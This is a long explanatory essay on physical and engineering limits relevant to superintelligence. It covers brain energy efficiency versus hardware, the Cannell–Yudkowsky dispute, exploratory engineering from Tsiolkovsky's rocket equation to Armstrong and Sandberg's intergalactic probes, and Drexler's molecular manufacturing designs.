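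One of his three worked examples, Zeus, is a ball of diamond-like material 9,000 km in radius and nearly twice as heavy as the Earth. It could perform up to 10^49 operations a second. But at the 4 K he assumes, it can radiate away only 10^10 watts, enough for 2.6 × 10^32 bit erasures a second. Fewer than one operation in 10^16 could therefore erase a bit, so almost all of its computing would have to be reversible. Nearly all of the interior would be wiring, with the processors in a shell 1,350 metres thick. A second example, a swarm of computers around a star like the Sun, could erase about 8 × 10^45 bits a second, but a message between distant parts would take 11 minutes on average.

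### Why these limits set no minimum

Lloyd's figure is an upper bound and doesn't show that any computer can get close to it, just as the speed of light doesn't show that a car can reach 500 km/h. His laptop would have to turn a kilogram of matter entirely into energy, about as much as a 20-megaton bomb releases, and control all of it perfectly while computing. *On the Interpretation of Energy as the Rate of Quantum Computation* calls this a "hypothetical limiting scenario". There is no design for such a machine. Lloyd gives "no guarantee that these limits will ever be attained" and thinks some of the extreme cases may be impossible to build.

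Lloyd is somewhat encouraged by small quantum computers, whose gates flip bits as fast as the theorem allows. *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025) confirms that quantum computers can reach the limit, and adds that living things process information far more slowly, except in some steps of photosynthesis. But E in these computers is only the energy that drives the gate. The energy in the machine's mass, which accounts for Lloyd's enormous number, is not used in the computation.

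Engineering limits are much closer. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that CMOS, the ordinary kind of silicon chip, could reach at most 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit calculations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of microprocessors at the time. This is also an upper bound, and it was meant to be accurate only to within a factor of ten. But because factories already produce CMOS chips in volume, the gap of 200 is a far better guide to what engineers might achieve than the gap of more than 10^30 between a present-day chip and Lloyd's laptop.

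### The brain as an existence proof

A human brain weighs about 1.4 kg, runs at body temperature and uses about 20 watts. People with such brains devised calculus, vaccines and the computer. That much matter and power is therefore enough to do anything that any one human mind has done. This is the firmest lower bound in the subject because it requires no forecast or calculation. It does not show that anyone can get the same result from silicon or will find the right software.

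Comparing brains with computers requires an estimate of how much computing a brain does. Joseph Carlsmith addressed this question in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy that drew on conversations with more than 30 experts. He assumes that a sufficiently powerful computer could in principle do any cognitive task that a brain can. One of his methods estimates the computing needed to model the brain's mechanisms closely enough to reproduce what it does. Another takes a brain region whose function artificial systems can already imitate, and scales up the computing they use to the whole brain. He also uses Landauer's limit and the brain's energy supply to set a maximum.

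The mechanistic method gives a much lower figure than Landauer's limit. Jacob Cannell, in *Brain Efficiency*, an online essay on brains and computer hardware, counts about 2 × 10^14 synapses, the connections between neurons. Each is active about once every two seconds, and each activation is equivalent to one to ten simple calculations. That gives 10^14 to 10^15 calculations a second, compared with the 7 × 10^21 erasures a second that Landauer's limit allows at 20 watts.

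Two physicists Carlsmith consulted expected such a gap. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert observes that a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit, and expects it to be far from the theoretical limits. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel thinks it very unlikely that the brain's computation is close to Landauer's limit. Both accept that some biological processes are very efficient, and Wolpert gives the example of the ribosome, which makes proteins.

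Counts of this kind measure the brain's parts rather than its abilities. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* notes that a person takes minutes to multiply two long decimals. By the measure engineers use for computers, that is less than a hundredth of a calculation per second. A pocket calculator is much faster without being cleverer than a person, so a chip that matches the brain's 10^15 calculations a second would not necessarily be as clever as a person.

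### Speed, copying and shared experience

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that human brains are nowhere near the limits of physics. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an entry in the book's online companion, says physics would permit minds that think at least tens of thousands of times faster than people, never eat or sleep, copy themselves and trade experiences. They would have these advantages even without any improvement in the quality of their thinking.

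The speed figure comes from comparing transistors with neurons. Transistors can switch a billion times a second or more, and the companion puts the fastest neurons at about a hundred spikes a second. If it takes a thousand transistor operations in sequence to do the work of one spike, a chip can do the work of a million spikes a second, which makes it 10,000 times faster than a neuron. The companion presents this as an illustration and notes that scientists don't agree on how many transistors it takes to model a neuron. Cannell puts the top firing rate at about a thousand spikes a second, which would cut the advantage to a factor of 1,000.

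He raises a more serious objection in the discussion around *Brain Efficiency*, which is that fast switching does not necessarily make thinking fast. He estimates that a graphics chip of 2021 could do about as many calculations a second as a brain, but had less than a thousandth of the memory that a brain-sized network needs. An engineer would therefore have to spread the network over about a thousand chips. Those chips could run a thousand copies of the network at human speed, but not one copy a thousand times faster, and a million chips would likewise run a million copies.

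If he is right, the speed the book claims would require hardware that keeps memory and calculation in the same place, as synapses do. But his objection strengthens the case for copying. A student needs years to acquire a surgeon's skill, whereas a trained network is a list of numbers that anyone with enough chips can run as often as they like. Cannell's thousand copies would share one set of numbers, so a lesson learned by one could improve them all. In a month of training, a thousand copies would collect 83 years of experience, so he thinks such a network could get the equivalent of a human lifetime's training in about that time. He puts the cost at about a million dollars, provided that somebody first discovers what we still don't know about how the brain works.

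### Is the brain already close to the limit?

In late 2021 Yudkowsky claimed that brains use about a million times more energy than thermodynamics requires. Cannell rejects this in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*. He believes the brain is within a factor of ten or so of the limit for a machine of its size. The answer affects what might happen after a machine first matches a human. Cannell reckons that a million-fold gap would leave room for perhaps two more decades of hardware improvement at the usual pace, and that capable AIs might make those gains much sooner. There would be little room for improvement if the gap were only tenfold.

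A rough calculation shows how Yudkowsky could have reached his number. A brain that spends 20 watts on 10^14 to 10^15 calculations a second uses at least 2 × 10^-14 joules for each. A digital multiplication of two eight-bit numbers erases at most 16 bits, which requires a minimum of about 5 × 10^-20 joules. The brain therefore uses at least 400,000 times the minimum, and perhaps 4 million times. To show that the brain is close to its limit, Cannell has to show that the minimum is far higher than this. He argues for three additional energy requirements, and *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, an online reply, disputes all of them. The table gives the figures in electronvolts (1 eV is 1.6 × 10^-19 joules).

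| Task | Cannell's minimum | The reply's minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Erase one bit reliably | 0.1 to 1 eV | About 0.02 eV |
| Multiply two numbers with eight-bit precision | About 6,000 eV | Less than 0.32 eV |
| Send one bit along a millimetre of wire | About 60,000 to 600,000 eV | None |

Cannell's figure for erasing a bit is higher because a bit needs a high energy barrier to protect it from random jolts. According to the reply, the barrier is needed, but the energy doesn't have to be wasted. A machine could in principle recover most of it and would have to lose only kT ln 2 as heat.

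Cannell assumes that the machine multiplies as a synapse does, by adding up a flow of charged particles. The flow is noisy, so eight-bit precision takes about 100,000 particles. According to the reply, nothing in physics requires a machine to multiply this way, since a digital circuit can do the same job.

The most technical argument was about wires. Cannell models a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, each of which must use energy to pass a bit to the next. He sees strong support for the model in its roughly correct predictions of how much energy wires in real chips use. The reply is that moving information is different from erasing it. For example, a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

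A prize contest on the question drew more than a hundred technical comments. Steven Byrnes, one of the winners, objected that on a wire a tenth of a millimetre long, the voltage rises along the whole length at once, so no tile copies anything from its neighbour. Another participant calculated from the published specifications of a coaxial cable that it would lose 0.9 watts over 100 metres while carrying up to 160 billion bits a second. That is about 350 eV per bit per millimetre, less than a hundredth of Cannell's lowest figure. The cable is much too thick to put in a chip, but a law of physics would have to hold for thick cables too.

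Cannell replied that he had only ever meant conventional computers, the irreversible kind that people know how to build, and agreed that he should say so more consistently. The contest's organiser, who had once given a talk supporting Cannell's view, became "much more skeptical" of it and thought the tile model was probably invalid, though he described himself as a layman. He still thought many of Cannell's points about trade-offs in brain and computer design were sensible.

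The critics have the stronger argument about thermodynamics. Cannell's fallback claim, that the brain is close to what engineers can achieve in practice, may still be true, but there is evidence against that too. At the efficiency limit that Ho and colleagues estimate for ordinary silicon, 10^15 four-bit calculations a second would take about 0.2 watts, a hundredth of what the brain uses. This comparison assumes that a four-bit calculation can do the work of a synapse, which nobody has established. It also leaves out the energy needed to fetch data. Cannell calculates that fetching every connection strength of a brain-sized network from memory three centimetres away, a hundred times a second, would alone take 300 kilowatts.

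Whole AI systems are still far less energy-efficient than the brain. Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026) report in *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI* that brains learn and adapt over a lifetime on orders of magnitude less energy than modern AI needs. This gap fits Cannell's view that the brain is hard to beat, but it would also exist if engineers had barely started to work on energy efficiency.

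### If Cannell is right

If no machine built in the next few decades can be much more energy-efficient than a brain, an AI that reached the brain's efficiency could not make itself a million times smarter by getting more computation out of each joule. Cannell argues mainly against this kind of scenario, in which an AI far surpasses human ability within hours or days on the computers that trained it.

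But a machine can use more energy than a brain. In the discussion around *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, one commenter says that efficiency isn't a crux for anything, even if an AI as able as a person needed a thousand times the brain's power. That would be 20 kilowatts, which costs about two dollars an hour at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, less than most experts earn. Someone else compares birds with aeroplanes. Birds fly a long way on few calories, but jet fuel is cheap, and an airliner gets from New York to London much sooner.

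Cannell's own figures also leave room for machines that think faster than the brain, though they would need more power. He estimates that a brain-like machine with memory and calculation in the same place would need about 10 watts to run at the brain's speed. Running a thousand times faster, it would need 10 kilowatts and do a year's thinking in under nine hours. A million times faster, it would need 10 megawatts, and he warns that a device the size of a brain would then become hotter than the surface of the Sun. His calculation assumes that the device loses heat only by radiation. One critic replies that water pumped at 100 metres a second through a branching network of pipes, with a total cross-section of 0.01 square metres, could carry away 400 megawatts as it warmed from freezing to boiling. No one has built such a machine or its cooling system, so a thousandfold speed-up is a much safer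 claim than a millionfold one.

A machine also doesn't have to fit inside a skull. Its larger size leaves room for more ability, but size alone doesn't provide it. Cannell notes that human brains are about three times larger than expected for a primate of our size, and attributes this to the unusually high value of language and culture. But he also reports that the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, the part of the brain most closely linked to reasoning, compared with about 20 billion in a human.

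Running many copies of an AI depends least on energy efficiency. At one kilowatt each, a billion human-level AIs would draw a terawatt, somewhat more than a quarter of the electricity the world generates. Cannell thinks the world could support billions of them if people chose to, and that better hardware could eventually cut the power each one needs to 10 watts, which would allow up to a trillion. His claims about energy are therefore compatible with the premise of Epoch AI's argument about a billion expert AIs, as long as someone works out how to build the first.

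Cannell's argument also leaves open how good the brain's methods of thinking are, because *Brain Efficiency* compares hardware and sets aside the learned methods that people use to discover theories or plan investments. One of its readers suggests that the brain's slowness may have ruled out whole families of methods. People recognise an object in a fraction of a second, which leaves time for only a dozen to a hundred steps between groups of neurons. A method that needed a thousand steps in a row could be much more efficient, but it could not have evolved in brains this slow. Cannell answers that long chains of steps usually waste energy on moving data around. Neither can point to such a method for general reasoning, so although one may exist, a cautious lower bound shouldn't rely on it.

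Cannell expects superintelligence, with mostly smooth progress leading to a singularity in about 2048. He disagrees with Yudkowsky chiefly about how suddenly it will come.

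## Designing with known physics: from rockets to interstellar probes

The human brain proves that a mind can run on 20 watts, but there is no natural example of a spacecraft that travels between galaxies, so anyone who wants to show that one is possible has to argue from physics. Eric Drexler calls this exploratory engineering, which means designing a machine that nobody can yet build in order to find out what better tools would make possible. According to LessWrong's *Exploratory engineering*, the work resembles the concept stage of an ordinary engineering project, but its goal is knowledge of what a future factory could produce rather than a product.

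Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) quotes Drexler's example of large rockets. In the early twentieth century, people already understood the physics of rocket propulsion well, but they lacked the engineering experience and metalworking techniques to build a large rocket.

### Good enough is easier to prove than exact

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler bases the method on a difference between science and engineering. A scientist who proposes a law of nature makes exact claims about everything the law covers, so one conflicting result can refute the law. An engineer only has to show that a particular object will work well enough under particular conditions. In Drexler's example, nobody needs to know the exact stress in a suspension bridge's cable, or the exact stress that would break it, as long as the stress in the cable is below the breaking stress.

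Suppose an engineer estimates a load at 10,000 tonnes, give or take 20%, and the strength of the cable at 30,000 tonnes, give or take 30%. In the worst case the load is 12,000 tonnes and the strength is 21,000, so the cable holds. Both estimates are rough, but the conclusion is safe. Such a conclusion can be safe even if the theory behind it is wrong. Engineers still plan spaceflights with Newton's theory of gravity, although experiments have refuted it and support Einstein's, because the two theories give nearly the same results for a spacecraft.

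To keep this advantage, exploratory designers use only well-tested physics. Szabo (1994), in *Theoretical Applied Science*, excludes wormholes because the theory is too new, and a breakthrough in long-range weather forecasting because it would require a scientific discovery. Drexler considers it logically impossible to predict what new science will contain, since nobody can know facts they have yet to learn. But it is possible to predict how an instrument will perform. Scientists predicted the quality of the Voyager spacecraft's pictures of Saturn's rings while the cameras were still drawings, although what the pictures showed surprised them.

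Exploratory designers also prefer a machine they can analyse to one that would perform better. Drexler expected the fastest very small computers to be electronic, but he also considered a mechanical one because the behaviour of electrons in complex networks of tiny parts was hard to calculate. Its signals would move about 100,000 times more slowly than in the electronic computers of the 1980s, but would travel only a millionth as far, so they would arrive in about a tenth of the time. In a chapter of his technical book *Nanosystems* (1992), Drexler calculates how much energy the moving rods in such a machine would lose and how often it would make errors. The lower bound set by this analysis would still hold if an electronic design proved faster.

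Finally, the designer leaves wide margins for error and, where possible, prepares alternatives. The margins help only with problems that somebody has thought of. In 1940 a moderate wind destroyed the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State four months after it opened. Its cables could easily carry the load, but the designers had not foreseen that a steady wind could make the deck twist more and more violently, which thicker cables would not have prevented.

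A design that meets all these conditions supports a claim about what people could build. Drexler compares technological progress to a race in which we can see the finishing line but can't tell what path the runners will take or how fast they will go. The space shuttle was clearly possible before anyone built it, yet forecasts missed its cost by billions of dollars and its first launch by several years. The route can also be unexpected. In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman saw that tiny machines could put molecules together to order, presumably including DNA. Biochemists later made DNA to order with chemical tricks instead of such machines.

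Drexler did not always keep to his own distinction. In the same book he forecast that molecular machines would "sweep the world within ten to fifty years", a period that ends in 2036.

### Tsiolkovsky's rocket

In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky argued that rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel. As Epoch AI points out, this was 41 years before any rocket reached space, if space begins 100 km up.

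A rocket moves forward by throwing exhaust backward. As it burns fuel it gets lighter, so each further kilogram of exhaust adds more speed than the last. Adding up all these small gains gives the rocket equation:

Δv = v ln(m₀/m₁)

Here Δv is the total change in speed, v is the speed of the exhaust, m₀ is the mass of the rocket with its fuel and m₁ is its mass without. Turned round, the equation gives the mass ratio that a mission requires:

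m₀/m₁ = e^(Δv/v)

Reaching a low orbit takes about 9.4 km/s, including losses to gravity and air resistance. Hydrogen burned with oxygen produces exhaust at about 4.4 km/s, so the ratio of the rocket's launch mass to its mass without fuel is e^(9.4/4.4), or about 8.5. That leaves 12% of the launch mass for the tanks, engines and cargo. With exhaust at 2 km/s, which is generous for gunpowder, the ratio is about 110 and less than 1% is left. A full drinks can weighs about 25 times as much as an empty one, so an empty gunpowder rocket, including its engine, would have to weigh less than a quarter as much as a drinks can relative to its contents.

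The hydrogen result also has a reasonable margin for error. If the exhaust turned out to be 10% slower, the ratio would rise from 8.5 to 10.7, which would make the rocket harder to build but not rule it out. The same error would raise the gunpowder ratio from 110 to 185.

The equation doesn't show that an engine can survive the heat, that pumps can feed it fast enough or that anyone can steer the rocket. Engineers solved these problems later, and at first without hydrogen. The German V-2, which reached space in 1944, burned alcohol, and the Soviet rocket that launched the first satellite in 1957 burned kerosene. Both are consistent with Tsiolkovsky's lower bound, which required only that some fuel be good enough.

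Tsiolkovsky's calculation ruled out solid fuels like gunpowder, but that conclusion held up less well. In 1961 the American Scout rocket put a satellite into orbit on solid fuel alone, and one working counterexample is enough to refute any upper bound. Scout's fuels were better than gunpowder, and it had four stages, each of which it dropped when empty. With exhaust at 2.5 km/s, four equal stages need a mass ratio of only about 2.6 each to reach orbit.

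### Clarke's satellites

In 1945 the writer Arthur C. Clarke proposed relaying radio, television and telephone calls through three satellites that would stay in fixed positions above the equator. Epoch AI puts him about 19 years ahead of events. The physics was much older. A satellite takes longer to complete an orbit the farther out it is, and its distance r from the Earth's centre follows from Newton's laws:

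r³ = GMT²/4π²

G is the gravitational constant, M is the Earth's mass and T is the time for one orbit. If T is the 23 hours and 56 minutes that the Earth takes to turn once, r is about 42,200 km, which puts the satellite some 35,800 km above the ground. From there it has a line of sight to almost half the globe. Three evenly spaced satellites cover everywhere between about 72° north and 72° south.

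Clarke pictured space stations with crew quarters. The satellites that made his idea work in the 1960s were small and uncrewed, because electronics had improved. As with the rocket, he correctly predicted what was possible but not what people would build.

### The designs nobody remembers

Epoch AI acknowledges that it picked these two cases to make its point, and that a list of every failed attempt might look far less encouraging. We would expect to see two famous successes whether nearly all such proposals worked or only one in a hundred did and people forgot the rest. Epoch AI adds that futurists' forecasts have a better record than many people assume, but it doesn't count the exploratory designs that failed.

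Such a count would be hard to make because most old designs have neither succeeded nor failed. In 1980 Robert Freitas published a design for a self-copying interstellar probe, and NASA had a plan for a self-copying factory on the Moon. Nobody has built either one or shown that it can't work. Drexler also recalls Charles Babbage, who never finished his brass computer because of constant redesign, trouble with accurate manufacturing and criticism of its cost. In 1991 the Science Museum in London completed a working calculating machine from another of Babbage's designs.

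Predictions with dates are easier to check. In 1981 CBS radio quoted a NASA scientist who said that engineers would be able to build self-replicating robots within twenty years. Drexler reports this approvingly and comments that the scientist had no doubt about the possibility, "only of when they will be built". Twenty years passed without such robots, but like Good's missed date for an ultraintelligent machine, this counts only against the forecast and not against the possibility of building them.

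According to Drexler, Leonardo da Vinci drew ball bearings some three hundred years before people used them, and gears with an improved tooth shape almost two centuries before anyone made them. But his flying machines could never have worked as he described them. Drexler's explanation is that the slow machines depended on geometry and leverage, which Leonardo understood, so they needed only harder and more accurate parts. The aircraft depended on aerodynamics, which did not yet exist as a science. Leonardo could be sure that flight was possible, because birds fly, but he could not calculate the forces on a wing or the power he needed.

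This explanation was made in hindsight, and one inventor is a tiny sample. But it suggests checking whether the laws that govern each part of a proposed machine are already known, and how much error the design can tolerate. Anyone can do this before the machine exists, which makes it a better test than the success rate of futurists in general. The case for molecular machines depends heavily on how well the proposals pass it.

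### From one Sun to other galaxies

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) use the method to argue that humanity could send self-copying machines to every galaxy it can still reach. They were interested in the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens. If humans could do this, older civilisations in millions of other galaxies could have reached us by now.

Armstrong and Sandberg add two assumptions to known physics. They assume that people will eventually be able to do anything that happens in nature, including building things that copy themselves and things that think, and that people can automate anything they can do. They expect such technology over the next few millennia. They admit that it is much harder to say when, how or whether someone will build a machine than to show that physics permits it. Their timetable of decades begins only once the automation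 exists.

**The cargo.** A probe carries a replicator, which lands on an asteroid or planet and builds whatever is needed there, including more probes. Armstrong and Sandberg choose a mass of 30 grams. The smallest design they cite, a molecular assembler, weighs about 4 × 10^-18 kg, but nobody knows how to make one. Freitas's 1980 design would weigh 500 tonnes and take 500 years to copy itself. They cite the acorn as an example between these two sizes. It can weigh as little as a gram, and it grows into a large solar-powered structure that makes more acorns. The replicator's instructions would add little mass, since a gram of DNA can hold about 9 × 10^20 bits. But an acorn grows in soil that other organisms have prepared, with air and water around it. No living thing does the same on an asteroid, so living things are evidence for only part of what the 30-gram replicator must do. Armstrong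 and Sandberg therefore also give results for 500 tonnes.

**Stopping.** A launcher at home gets the probe up to speed, but the probe has to slow itself down. Near the speed of light, c, the rocket equation becomes

Δv = c tanh((v/c) ln(m₀/m₁))

and at low speeds it gives the same answer as Tsiolkovsky's. Armstrong and Sandberg put the exhaust speed of a nuclear fission rocket at 4.0% of c. To stop from half the speed of light, it needs a mass ratio of about a million, so 30 grams of cargo require a probe of 31 tonnes. They round this up to 35. The rocket also has to break up its own reactors and tanks as it goes and throw them out as exhaust.

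This calculation has very little room for error, unlike Tsiolkovsky's. It assumes that the engine gets 90% of the theoretical energy out of its uranium. Reactor designs of the time could reach a little over 50%, and Armstrong and Sandberg concede that their claim to be conservative may be weakest here. At 50%, the same equation gives a probe of about 3,500 tonnes, more than a hundred times as heavy as at 90%.

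Their fuel would also decay on the way. Uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years, and a probe at half the speed of light covers some 350 million light-years in that time. The farthest target galaxies are about 4 billion light-years away. Thorium's half-life is twenty times longer and a reactor can turn it into fuel, so it may solve the problem, but it would require a different rocket design. The fusion version has a similar problem because it burns tritium, which has a half-life of 12 years. Helium-3 is stable and could replace the tritium.

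**Dust.** At 99% of the speed of light, a grain of a few billionths of a gram hits as hard as a grenade. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the probe can survive anything weaker and has no shield. If A is the area it presents to the dust, d the distance and ρ the density of dangerous grains, the number of probes to launch for each one expected to arrive is

R = e^(dAρ)

For an area of one square centimetre, they get about 31 for the most distant galaxies and round it up to 40. This number grows exponentially with the density of dust, so ten times as much dust would raise it from 31 to about 700 trillion. They name the dust and rocket efficiency as the most vulnerable parts of the design.

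The assumed cross-section of one square centimetre deserves as much suspicion. Armstrong and Sandberg say the probe only needs to fold up this tightly while it coasts, but 35 tonnes of solid uranium with that cross-section would be a rod about 18 km long. A shorter, wider probe would meet far more dust and would need the shielding that they left out. They mention one possibility, a light shield flying ahead to break up grains and a magnetic field to deflect the fragments, but don't analyse it.

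The energy comes from a Dyson swarm, a huge number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. Armstrong and Sandberg propose dismantling Mercury to build them. Half the planet's mass, spread over a sphere as wide as its orbit, comes to 3.92 kg per square metre, enough for a layer of iron half a millimetre thick. A mirror can be a much thinner film on struts, so half of Mercury is more than enough material.

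Lifting all of Mercury into space takes 1.8 × 10^30 joules, about as much energy as the Sun gives out in 80 minutes. The collectors needed to capture that energy don't exist yet, so the work starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface. A third of the sunlight becomes useful power, and a tenth of that power lifts material. Half of the material is good enough for collectors, which take five years to make and put in place. The collectors then beam power back to Mercury to lift more material.

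We can roughly check how fast the swarm grows. Sunlight at Mercury delivers about 9,000 watts per square metre, so the first square kilometre of panels provides 300 megawatts for lifting material. Lifting a kilogram off Mercury takes about nine megajoules, so the panels can lift 33 kg a second, or 5 million tonnes in five years. Half of that material makes 670 square kilometres of collectors, a 670-fold increase. The whole swarm needs 4.2 × 10^16 square kilometres, and six such increases, which take 30 years, are more than enough. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that Mercury would be gone after 31 years and 85 days, with most of it removed in the last four years.

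"Eternity in Six Hours" assumes full automation and lets energy alone limit how quickly mines and factories can multiply. Heat is a harder problem, which the paper mentions only as a worry about cooling the planet's core. If the launchers on the surface wasted as much energy as they put into the material, the waste heat, averaged over four years, would be about 190 megawatts for every square metre of Mercury. To radiate that much, the surface would have to be hotter than the Sun's. If it had to stay at 1,000 K, shedding the same heat would take some 13,000 years. Better launchers and large radiators in space would help, but the paper's estimate of 31 years to dismantle Mercury is still not a cautious one.

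Armstrong and Sandberg suggest launching probes with coilguns, which accelerate an object using a row of electromagnets, and assume that half the energy ends up in the probe. A coilgun accelerating a probe at 100,000 times Earth's gravity would need a barrel about 14 million km long to reach half the speed of light. They note that lasers or particle beams would not need a barrel. They don't work out any of these launchers in detail, but they would be very surprised if none could be made to work.

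The table gives their results for three kinds of rocket. Each time is how long the complete swarm would take to collect the energy for all the launches.

| | Fission | Fusion | Antimatter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch speed (share of light speed) | 50% | 80% | 99% |
| Mass of each probe | 35 tonnes | 15 tonnes | 5 kg |
| Galaxies within reach | 116 million | 762 million | 4.13 billion |
| Probes per galaxy | 2 | 2 | 40 |
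| Energy collection, 30-gram replicator | 30 minutes | 6 hours | 2.3 hours |
| Energy collection, 500-tonne replicator | 938 years | 11,400 years | 4,390 years |

The number of galaxies a probe can reach is limited because the expansion of the universe is speeding up, so a slower probe will never catch the more distant ones. The six hours in the title are the energy figure for fusion, not a launch schedule. The journeys themselves take millions or billions of years.

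The argument is strongest on energy. If the fission probe weighed 3,500 tonnes, the swarm would need about two days of sunlight instead of half an hour. Even the 500-tonne replicator, almost 17 million times heavier than the one Armstrong and Sandberg prefer, would need less than a thousand years of sunlight with fission rockets. They also point out that most parts of the plan have alternatives, such as braking against the magnetic field of the target galaxy. A civilisation with fully automated industry and thousands of years to spare would therefore have enough energy for the attempt. It is much less certain that a probe could survive the dust and still work after a billion years, and a larger energy supply doesn't remove that uncertainty.

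### Hanson's objection

Robin Hanson admires Drexler's engineering. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, on Overcoming Bias, he agrees that physics permits manufacturing far beyond anything we have, and he doubts that much in *Nanosystems* is badly wrong. But he objects that such work gives little indication of how soon anyone will get there. Drexler's conclusions would fit a world in which technology advances at the present rate for a few more centuries, or one in which progress slows tenfold and continues for millennia.

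Hanson guessed that in the 27 years since *Engines of Creation*, the world had come 10% to 30% of the way to full nanotechnology, without any noticeable acceleration, and that one to three centuries remained. Simple proportion gives a somewhat shorter wait, about 63 years at 30% (27 × 70/30) and 243 years at 10% (27 × 90/10). Both figures assume that someone can judge how far we have come toward a technology that hasn't been built. Hanson said he would love to hear more expert estimates.

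Hanson was especially critical of Drexler's later book *Radical Abundance*, which expects nanotechnology to arrive suddenly. He warned readers not to "confuse a clear vision with a short distance". He found no argument for a sudden arrival except that a finished nanotechnology could do many things quickly. He replied that jet aircraft can cross the world in a day, but this hardly meant that the first country with any industry could conquer it.

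*Engines of Creation* argues that change could be sudden. Drexler expected engineers to use computers to design products for molecular factories before the factories existed. Once someone built the first factory, years of design work could become hardware very quickly. This makes fast change after the breakthrough more plausible, but it gives no reason to expect the breakthrough sooner.

A reader of Hanson's post answered that one or two centuries seemed right if human minds did the work, but that progress could well speed up if machine intelligence played a large part. Hanson's estimate leaves out this possibility because it extrapolates from 27 years of human research. How much machine intelligence would shorten the wait depends on how much of the time is spent thinking. Suppose 200 years of work remain, with 150 spent on thinking and 50 on experiments and construction that can't be sped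 up. If machines think a hundred times faster than people, the thinking takes a year and a half, but the whole project still takes more than 50 years. If experiments and construction account for only ten of the 200 years, the same machines finish in about twelve.

### Stating what the AI can do

Neither Hanson nor his critic specified the machines they had in mind. In an Epoch AI newsletter, JS Denain and Anson Ho propose adding such a specification to exploratory engineering. Analysts would define a technology, state their assumptions about the AI, and then estimate the time or resources required. The proposal reflects Denain and Ho's views, not those of Epoch AI as a whole.

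Their example of a concrete definition is a probe that can land in a new star system, build copies of itself from local materials and launch them onward at a large fraction of the speed of light. "Advanced space travel" would be too vague, because two people could agree that it is ten years away and mean different things. The assumptions should cover the number of AI workers, their equipment and how fast the AIs run. The analyst then changes the assumptions to see which ones affect the answer. Epoch AI asks, for example, how much sooner nanotechnology would arrive with a large number of AIs that match people in ability and speed, and what would change if they worked a hundred times faster.

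Epoch AI finds two common shortcuts inadequate. Economists estimate how much AI would speed up GDP growth, but even if AI raised world GDP a hundredfold, we couldn't tell from that figure whether people had spread to other star systems. Others point out that fruit flies can double their numbers in days, which shows that physical things can multiply quickly but not that AI-run factories would.

*Eternity in six hours* shows how much the procedure would add. Armstrong and Sandberg define their technology precisely and calculate the resources, but they assume only that the AI can automate any task. They allow five years for making collectors and moving them into orbit, an estimate that isn't based on any particular workforce, and much of their timetable depends on it. The same rough calculation gives more than half a century for dismantling Mercury if each cycle takes ten years, and about a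 decade if each takes one.

An analyst following Epoch AI's procedure would have to say which machines do the work in those five years, how many there are at the start and how long each takes to build another. They would also have to include the waste heat, which more AI workers could reduce only by finding a better design. Epoch AI knows of only one public calculation that makes its assumptions about AI explicit in this way, Damon Binder's work on how quickly an economy with abundant robot labour could multiply its solar power.

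## Molecular manufacturing: a disputed bound

Eric Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992) applies exploratory engineering to molecular manufacturing, in which factory machines build products by placing molecules with atomic precision. If the design is sound, a superintelligence able to build such factories could multiply its industry within days. Scientists have disputed the design for decades, which makes it the hardest test of whether a design on paper can set a lower bound.

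### What *Nanosystems* claims

Chemists usually mix molecules in a liquid, let them collide at random, and choose conditions that favour the reaction they want. Drexler proposed mechanosynthesis, in which a machine holds a reactive molecule and presses it against a chosen spot on a workpiece. In his "nanofactory", conveyors carry small molecules to tiny positioning arms, and larger arms join the resulting parts into bigger parts, until the product is big enough to pick up. The machinery is made of stiff materials such as diamond and works in a sealed vacuum.

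Open Philanthropy lists the performance that Drexler calculated, including:

- positioning of molecules to within about 0.1 nanometres, roughly the width of a small atom
- more than a million operations a second for each device
- assembly of a one-kilogram object in less than 10,000 seconds, or under three hours
- production systems that can double themselves in the same time
- materials with a tensile strength above 5 × 10^10 pascals, some twenty times that of strong steel wire.

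The speed comes mostly from small size. An arm one metre long that moves at a metre a second takes about a second for each stroke, so an arm a millionth as long, moving at the same speed, takes about a millionth of a second.

A rough calculation shows that the figures are consistent. A device that places one atom at a time, a million times a second, places ten billion atoms in 10,000 seconds. A factory could therefore copy itself in that time if it contained no more than ten billion atoms per device, including the device's share of the motors, conveyors and walls. That many atoms would make a cube of diamond almost 400 nanometres across. Drexler's smallest mechanisms are tens to hundreds of nanometres across, so the doubling time is plausible if the devices work as he says.

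Drexler's earlier book, *Engines of Creation*, discussed a wider range of machines than *Nanosystems*. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015), he describes its standard of proof as less conservative and complains that people often treat criticism of one book as criticism of the other.

### The missing route

A nanofactory could make the parts for another nanofactory, but nobody can currently build the first one. *Nanosystems* analyses the finished machinery in detail but contains far less on how to build it starting from present tools.

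Drexler would start with biological molecules that assemble themselves in water into a kind of 3D printer, with motors that move its head in steps of about a nanometre. People would use it to build stiffer and more capable machines, and gradually do without the water. In the 2015 conversation, he said that soft machines are difficult to design but fairly simple to make, whereas hard ones are simple to design but nobody can make them yet. He had not written much about the transition away from water, in which soft machines would be used to build hard ones.

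Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, two other advocates of molecular manufacturing, prefer to work with hard materials from the start by placing atoms with a scanning probe microscope, which senses a surface with an extremely fine tip.

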